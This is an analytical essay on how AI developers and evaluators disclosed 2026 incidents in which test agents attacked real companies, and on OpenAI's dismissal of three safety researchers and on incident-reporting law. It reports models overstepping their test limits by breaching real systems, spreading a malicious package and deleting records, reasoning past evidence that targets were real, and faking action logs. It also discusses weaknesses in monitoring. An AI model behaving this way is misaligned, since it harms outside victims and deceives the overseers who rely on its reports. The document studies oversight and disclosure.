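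In mid-August, Irregular published its findings and wrote that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". Google did not comment until a month later. Perhaps Irregular didn't count Google as relevant because Google had decided not to announce anything. But a reader would reasonably have concluded that no other customer was involved, so Google's silence would have looked innocent.

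The companies also spoke in nearly the reverse of the order unravelling predicts. By their own accounts, Google's incidents were fairly mild because the model stopped each time, while one of Anthropic's models kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. By that theory, Google should have been keen to distinguish itself from Anthropic, but it spoke last and cited the mildness of its incidents as a reason for saying nothing.

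One explanation is that the public doesn't sort incidents by severity as carefully as the theory assumes. A headline about Gemini hacking three companies looks much like one about Claude hacking three companies. Announcing that a search found no incidents is risky too, because a later discovery would make the company look careless or dishonest. Some companies with nothing to hide may therefore stay silent, which makes silence less informative than in the example.

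### What Irregular and Anthropic left out

Candour depends on detail as well as speed. Irregular's findings gave no dates or total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular attributed the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic had already written that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

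Irregular's customers are the companies whose models it tests, so it had a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing them. It published after they had commented, perhaps out of ordinary courtesy, so the firm with the best view of all four companies' incidents added little to what the public already knew. The UK AI Security Institute, which sells nothing to AI developers, named the models in its own report, counted the incidents and gave the times it detected them.

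Anthropic published far more detail than Meta or Irregular, but its first interpretation was too favourable. Its July search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its intended target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company before it stopped.

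Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). It argued that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour. On 9 September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that changed several parts of the July account.

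| Subject | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three | Four |
| Main explanation | Closer to an operational failure | The models' behaviour was misaligned |
| Damage by Opus 4.7 | It extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| The research model's decision to stop | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns |

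Anthropic had at first relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

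Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and attributed the mistake partly to wanting to disclose quickly. That is plausible, since it published only six days after finding the incidents. But if haste were the only cause, we would expect rushed statements to make companies look too bad about as often as too good. Anthropic's first account and OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face both made the company look too good, although two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

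The correction is stronger evidence of candour than the first post. No outsider is known to have shown that Anthropic's July interpretation was wrong, and the new interpretation was worse for its reputation. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. But it had arranged for METR to investigate the same incidents, so METR might soon have contradicted a flattering interpretation.

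Preparing for METR's review also led Anthropic to the fourth incident. In August, while collecting transcripts to share, staff found a set that the first search had missed, including one of a January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The prospect of outside review therefore helped the company learn about its own incidents and gave it more reason to report them accurately.

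ETV Bharat noted that Anthropic reported the fourth incident after a researcher, apparently Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety. That order is correct, but it doesn't show that the resignation prompted the disclosure. Anthropic had promised a fuller analysis before Coxon left, but its 31 August post still referred to only three incidents, and it hasn't said what day it identified the fourth.

Anthropic's agreement with METR initially ran for eight weeks, gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed staff to share confidential information. Its terms were much broader than those OpenAI had set for the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that in early November METR's investigation was still separate from its published work on Anthropic's research speed.

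Anthropic's experience is also a reason to be cautious about Google's explanation. Google said Gemini had believed the three websites were part of its test and had stopped when it realised they weren't. Anthropic had said much the same about its research model in July, before reruns suggested that the model might easily have continued. Google may have run similar experiments, but it didn't describe any in its brief statement to reporters.

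### Examples that only METR saw

Companies can also disclose a safety problem to an outside evaluator while keeping the details from the public. Anthropic did this with its August 2026 risk report, in which it argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists uncomfortable admissions that were already in the public version, including training directly on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering these problems, so fear of exposure explains their disclosure less well than it explains OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face.

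METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

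Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public could learn METR's overall judgement but not examine the examples behind it.

Anthropic may have withheld the examples because they could help someone evade its monitoring, because they were embarrassing, or both. But an evaluator who has seen everything can at least say whether the missing material makes the company look better or worse, and METR reported that the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look worse.

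The public got a more reassuring picture than METR did, as was also the case with METR's separate finding about the pace of Anthropic's research. This is a reason to treat the public version of such a report as somewhat optimistic, but two reviews of one company's material can't establish how optimistic. METR might also be less likely to mention withheld material when it made no difference.

Outside review can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, then updated its review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. Anthropic accepted such scrutiny even as its commercial stakes grew. METR's critical October review came out weeks before the company planned to list its shares, in what could be the largest public offering ever, according to KSL.

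### Why Anthropic spoke first and Google last

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both say their mission is to benefit humanity, disclosed their Irregular incidents before any known press report of them. Meta and Google, which are more conventional companies, spoke about theirs after reporters had the story. This fits the prediction that people who see their role as serving the public disclose more.

This is weak support, however. If the four companies had spoken in random order, Anthropic and OpenAI would have been the first two one time in six. Selling AI is also nearly their whole business, while Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising, so a reputation for handling AI carefully may be worth more to Anthropic and OpenAI. Mission and business model divide the four companies in the same way, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered.

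Rivals' disclosures clearly had some influence. Anthropic said that OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face had prompted its search, and Anthropic's search led Irregular to alert the others. Each admission also made the next one less embarrassing. Meta's spokesperson described its breach as similar to those at other companies, a comparison Meta could not have made two weeks earlier. But by mid-August Google had more rivals' disclosures to point to than any of the others had when they disclosed, and it still said nothing. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Google confirmed its own two days later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had the story.

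Severity might explain part of the difference between Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's models had taken real data and spread malicious software, so staying silent would have looked worse if the facts came out later. Google's incidents may have seemed too small to announce. But OpenAI's Irregular incident also appears to have been limited to one website, and OpenAI disclosed it within a week.

Legal advice could have discouraged any of the companies from speaking publicly, especially after state attorneys general took an interest in OpenAI's breach. The Record pointed out that the Irregular breaches might raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. A cautious lawyer might have told a company to inform only the victims and the authorities, which is roughly what Google did. Reporting laws may also have required some of the private notifications. No company has published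 the advice it received, so this explanation is untested.

Anthropic's position on 24 July is the most informative part of the comparison. The first two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the attacks, and Irregular didn't know about the misconfiguration. In the earlier invented example, admitting an incident cost a company \$50 million, while silence cost \$10 million on average if the chance of exposure was 5%, so a company that cared only about money would have kept quiet. Anthropic instead told the victims, which raised the chance of exposure, and then told the public.

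But disclosure can also have marketing value, especially for a company that sells itself as careful. Suppose disclosing first would win Anthropic \$45 million in goodwill from customers, recruits and regulators. The net cost of disclosure would fall to \$5 million, less than the expected cost of silence, so even a purely selfish company would disclose. Anthropic's July post praised OpenAI for publishing its report and then listed several ways in which Anthropic's own incidents compared favourably. The goodwill figure is invented, and nobody outside the company knows whether its leaders expected any such benefit.

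Comparing two disclosures by the same company avoids some of these problems, because its mission and business stay the same. OpenAI disclosed the Irregular incident six days after hearing of it, when Anthropic had already drawn attention to the testing firm. It disclosed the RubyGems attack about four months after it happened, and only after outside researchers had traced it. If OpenAI knew about the attack during those months, the contrast suggests that the risk of exposure mattered more than its mission. Otherwise, the contrast isn't evidence of how willing it was to disclose. An internal message showing when OpenAI's staff first recognised the RubyGems attack, or why Google's staff decided in late July that their incident didn't warrant an announcement, would be more useful than adding a fifth company to the table.

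## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. About five weeks after they published their report, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext. If they are right, OpenAI punished Korbak for a kind of disclosure it had assigned him to make.

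Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and before that he was a founding member of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined "pacing", the term used in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter.

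### The leak inquiry

Leading AI models work through problems in a written "chain of thought", which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. Newer designs might do more of this reasoning where nobody can read it. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by Hindustan Times.

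On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with an outside safety researcher to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving the outlet confidential information, and the three deny sharing any outside the company.

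### Two accounts

The dismissals became public on 1 October, and the three researchers published their letter a week later. The table compares what they say OpenAI told them with their replies and OpenAI's public comments.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
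| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior staff supported the work, and he never shared company secrets | Same as for Korbak |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | The access itself was not the problem |

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reprinted. The company said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. According to KJZZ, OpenAI also said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

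Korbak says OpenAI didn't specify what he had told METR or when, and put nothing in writing. He believes it really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly voiced much the same worry, so the warning alone seems an odd reason to dismiss someone. OpenAI may have objected more to his pressing for limits that would bind it and its competitors.

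OpenAI has not published its investigation, the policies it says the three broke, or the messages it objected to. The researchers have not published the messages either, and some may no longer exist. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If so, using them is poor evidence of wrongdoing, but messages that could have cleared him may have been lost. METR presumably knows much of what he told it, but declined to comment.

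OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and a detailed accusation could also reveal the secret it was trying to protect. But OpenAI publicly accused the three of a further breach without saying what it was, so they had nothing specific to answer. In their letter, they mention a rumour inside the company about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised this with them.

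Critics have also pointed to the timing. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by whistleblower advocates, notes that Sam Altman endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. On 29 September, Greg Brockman signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals came two days later. The leak inquiry had begun before the accord, so it explains the timing at least as well as a wish to weaken outside evaluation does, though the sequence is still embarrassing for OpenAI.

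### The dismissals of 2024

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to reasoning research. OpenAI accused both of leaking information, but it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. As thezvi notes, Aschenbrenner, unlike Korbak, says the company told him exactly which action led to his dismissal. That gave him a specific charge to dispute in public, and OpenAI may have learned from this to say less the next time.

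Two similar episodes make a pretext only somewhat more plausible. Safety researchers talk to outside experts more than most staff do, so they have more chances to break a confidentiality rule and come under suspicion more easily when something leaks. Reporters are also more interested in the dismissal of a safety researcher than that of a salesperson. To judge whether OpenAI treats safety staff more harshly, we would need to know how it punishes similar breaches by other staff.

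### One job, two definitions

An employee who works with an outside evaluator has to provide what the evaluator needs while protecting the company's secrets, and people at OpenAI disagreed about how to balance the two. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI approved a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. He communicated with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help read the agents' logs, through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. OpenAI had approved contact with the investigators, but not every channel he used and perhaps not everything he told them.

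The letter says that OpenAI was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along, while OpenAI says its policies were clear. These accounts could both be true if the general rule against sharing confidential information was clear but nobody had written down how it applied to METR. Korbak could then have believed he was doing his job while a security officer believed Korbak was breaking the rules.

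How people see their role may affect how they interpret such a rule, and therefore what they disclose, even if they all intend to follow the rules. An employee who thinks the job is to help the public learn what happened will tend to read an unclear rule generously, while a colleague who sees the evaluator as a guest of the company will read it strictly.

Balesni's position was even harder because the safety problem he wanted to discuss was closely tied to a trade secret. It is difficult to argue against a particular model design without revealing that somebody is considering it. He says he removed the sensitive details, but he and OpenAI could easily have disagreed about which details were sensitive.

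### Why unclear limits deter more speech

The three researchers wrote that if conduct OpenAI considered normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next, everyone there "is left guessing where the line is". People who have to guess may keep quiet about things they are allowed to say.

Suppose an engineer could tell an evaluator about ten subjects, but the company forbids two of them. As in the earlier invented example, speaking about each subject is worth \$300,000 to the engineer, and dismissal would cost \$2 million. If the engineer knows which two subjects are forbidden, they discuss the other eight. Otherwise, each subject carries a 20% risk of dismissal, for an expected cost of \$400,000. That exceeds the \$300,000 benefit, so the engineer discusses none of them.

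Milder punishment reverses the result. If crossing the limit cost the engineer only \$1 million, the expected cost would be \$200,000 per subject, and the engineer would speak about all ten, including the two forbidden ones. When limits are unclear, people stay silent if they expect severe punishment and cross the limits by accident if they don't. An OpenAI employee who thought the company was forgiving might have spoken freely in August and stopped in October, even if no written rule had changed.

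Anthropic set a clearer limit when it gave METR staff employee-like access that autumn. It told its own staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. Engineers may think these exceptions are too broad, but they know about them before they speak.

### Clearer but narrower rules

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but these give much narrower access than Altman endorsed in September.

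Apollo's evaluators can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI first, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, which traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, said none of the four groups can read the company's Slack. OpenAI said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

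These terms should reassure approved staff, because they now know they may talk. But the terms worry an engineer who isn't on the list, because OpenAI will learn of the approach before the evaluator hears any details. OpenAI can approve people who know about the subjects it expects to discuss, but it may well not have thought to approve the employee who has noticed something unexpected.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. Apollo has already used this right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*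 (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

The dismissals probably did not cause these restrictions. Balesni says that in the week he left, outside evaluators were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that the terms fell far short of what Altman had promised.

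### Have the remaining staff gone quiet?

The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies that the company's handling of the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Such fear can produce a chilling effect, in which people who have not been punished stop speaking because they have seen what happened to others. The letter asked OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's leaders told staff that they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

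Korbak later said that colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. This is the closest thing to testimony from the remaining staff, but it is second-hand and comes from someone with an interest in the dispute. Frightened employees have good reason not to confirm it under their own names. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in late October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. Their request shows that some members of Congress were concerned, but it doesn't establish that staff were afraid.

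*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, wrote in *The Atlantic* that autumn that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants. He had already quit by then, so his article is not evidence of what people who stayed felt able to say.

Shortly after the dismissals, thezvi observed that nobody still at OpenAI had commented on them. Fear would explain this, as would a convincing private explanation from managers or ordinary reluctance to discuss a colleague's dismissal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents, and lawyers commonly advise staff to say little during a lawsuit. The dismissals also removed three of the company's more outspoken safety researchers, so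 public criticism from its staff would probably fall even if nobody else had changed their behaviour.

Continued criticism would not prove that staff feel safe either. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". The earlier effect may have faded, or it may have applied only to specific findings. The number of internal reports and unprompted approaches to evaluators before and after the dismissals would be better evidence than public posts. OpenAI could probably count many of these, but outsiders can't.

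### What the dispute means for prediction

If the researchers are right, employees can be punished for disclosing safety problems even when disclosure is part of their job, so a job description is a poor guide to whether speaking up is safe. If OpenAI is right, the researchers broke rules on sensitive information, and the case is little evidence of how the company treats people who disclose safety problems through approved channels.

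The remaining staff may have to act without knowing which account is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer who works with evaluators used to see a 1% chance of being dismissed for doing the job as assigned. If dismissal would cost the engineer \$2 million, the expected cost was \$20,000. The engineer now thinks there is a one in four chance that the researchers are right, in which case the risk is 20%, and otherwise still 1%. The overall risk rises to 5.75% and the expected cost to \$115,000. An engineer who thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth would therefore still have reason to tell an evaluator less.

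## Legal duties and protected channels

Laws can require companies to disclose incidents and can protect employees who report them, regardless of what the companies or employees believe AI development is for. If legal duties outweigh other motives, companies with different missions should disclose similar things once they face the same law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, offers an early test. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

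### What companies must report under SB 53

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue of more than \$500 million. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large.

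Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test that was meant to bring it out doesn't count.

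A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than \$1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes human control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly may never have to report anything. If OpenAI didn't know about the RubyGems attack until outsiders traced it, even a much broader law with the same deadlines would not have made it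 report sooner.

Reports to the state under SB 53 aren't public disclosures either, because the act exempts them from California's public records law. Officials may still pass them to legislators, the governor and other agencies.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to \$1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Changes to the bill cut the maximum from \$10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In the earlier invented example, telling the truth cost a company \$50 million and being caught later cost \$200 million, so secrecy was cheaper only while the chance of exposure was below 25%. Adding a \$1 million penalty to the cost of being caught lowers that threshold to 24.9%, and adding \$10 million would have lowered it to 23.8%.

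But the penalty is not the only deterrent to breaking a clear law. A company's lawyers will probably advise against it, and proof of a violation could help anyone who sues. SB 53 may also make violations more likely to be exposed, because employees can report them with legal protection.

### What employees can report

SB 53 gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the term probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

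| Who reports | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if it breaks no law; a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
| Any other employee | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
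| Contractor | Not protected by either law | – |

Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. SB 53 therefore protects an employee who learns that a company has hidden a critical safety incident and tells the attorney general. It doesn't protect someone who warns that a flawed safeguard might kill 20 people, unless the flaw also breaks a law. LawAI points out that the wording seems to exclude even a risk of 49 deaths.

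SB 53 does not protect contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for danger. Its list of people whom employees can tell also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. The law would therefore do little for someone in the position of Tomek Korbak, whose dispute with OpenAI was partly about how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator.

A covered employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A vague accusation of a breach of trust would probably not meet that standard. State officials can also fine a company for retaliation, but only up to \$10,000 per violation, according to LawAI.

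Compensation could matter more to the hypothetical engineer, who saw a 30% chance of losing \$2 million by reporting. If a lawsuit would recover half that loss, the expected cost of reporting would fall from \$600,000 to \$300,000, which equals the value the engineer placed on reporting apart from any sense of duty. Even a weak sense of duty would then lead the engineer to report. But a court can't make other companies hire someone who reported, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's stronger protection against dismissal had little measurable effect on whether employees exposed fraud.

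### "Did not meet the threshold"

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The intrusion had caused no known deaths or injuries, and the known damage was far below \$1 billion, so three of SB 53's four definitions of a reportable incident clearly did not apply.

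The fourth definition, on deception, is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only deception in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, Wijk and colleagues reported that some agents had faked records of their actions. This arguably involved deception, but to meet the definition it would also have to reveal a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

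If Snow was right, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to admit responsibility. A broader law with a 15-day deadline would not have sped up the admission, since OpenAI told the public a day after it found the evidence. Under that law, Google, which took about seven weeks to speak publicly, would have had to report its breaches by about mid-August. But the report would have been confidential, and Google says it had already notified the authorities.

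The duty to report apparently never applied to the intrusion, so we can learn little from it about whether such a duty outweighs other motives. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Slightly more evidence should be available in 2027. From 1 January that year, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report annually on what covered employees have reported. Both must send the Legislature and the governor anonymised, combined information. If the first incident report contains no incidents, it could be because none met the definition, because companies failed to notice them, or because companies broke the law by not reporting them.

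### What an investigation brought out

California has learned more by investigating OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company at the end of September as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued the company in November, and the state said OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

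This is some of the best evidence that legal pressure makes companies disclose information they haven't volunteered. But the state hasn't explained exactly what it counts as a loss of control, and OpenAI was still searching its records and announcing incidents as it went, so it may have intended to publish the rest. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation, while the company says it has engaged constructively.

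The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. A company that worries about such general laws has a reason to be careful about what it says, whether or not an incident meets the reporting threshold.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

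OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety standards across the industry. Its proposal would help with a weakness in SB 53, which is that companies can't report incidents they don't detect. The new rules would also bind OpenAI.

The proposal could also help OpenAI commercially if it made competitors pay for better monitoring. OpenAI had already paid for its own, which it said had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could protect established companies from newer ones, but that the safeguards might be needed anyway.

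The threat to small companies seems limited for now, because SB 53 covers only developers that train very large models and fines only those with high revenue. The rules would mostly affect OpenAI's big competitors, which can afford to comply. Supporting the proposal also improved OpenAI's image while several states were investigating the company.

OpenAI's earlier position is similarly hard to interpret. In a letter to Newsom titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), its chief global affairs officer, argued against duplicate state rules, and the company warned that early-stage teams often couldn't afford to comply. That argument was public-spirited, but it also favoured lighter rules for OpenAI. A year later, OpenAI gave a different public-spirited argument for stricter rules. Its statements about regulation are therefore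 poor evidence of its motives. Neither position required it to reveal anything about its own models.

In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November a panel of four experts recommended that companies report more kinds of incidents and report critical ones within 48 hours. It also wanted to protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported.

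The panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they are invited back. If the state assigned the work, an auditor who wrote a harsh report would have less to lose. These are only recommendations, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

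### Europe's rules and a bill in Congress

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign, sets deadlines for a first report:

| What happened | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
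| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code's category for cybersecurity breaches doesn't require a death, so it fits the incidents of 2026 much better than California's definition does. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. The European deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, a weakness they share with California's.

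EU whistleblower law protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI notes that protecting relatives is especially relevant in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. EU law can also protect people who go to the press, for example if they have already reported a problem and nobody acted, or if the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and it isn't clear how much the rules would help an engineer whose job and employer are in California.

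US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related dangers to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring that more than 50 people be at risk. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Company reporting channels

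SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and violations of the law internally. The company must update whoever made the report every month on its investigation. At least every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with senior officers and directors, except any that accuse them personally. Such a rule might have given OpenAI's directors another source of information in 2023, when the board complained that Sam Altman had not been candid with it.

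OpenAI published a version of its Raising Concerns Policy in January 2026, the month the law took effect. The law requires companies to provide a reporting channel and notify covered employees of their rights, but not to publish their policies. Publication lets outsiders check whether a policy allows staff to go to regulators, and lets job applicants compare companies.

In its summer 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. It noted that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its restrictive exit terms. AIWI also found few published policies, and heard from staff who distrusted their company's channel.

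A written policy isn't evidence that anyone uses it. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and if the accusation is true, OpenAI's policy didn't prevent it. Companies can also change voluntary promises. According to KQED, a more recent edition of the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain limits.

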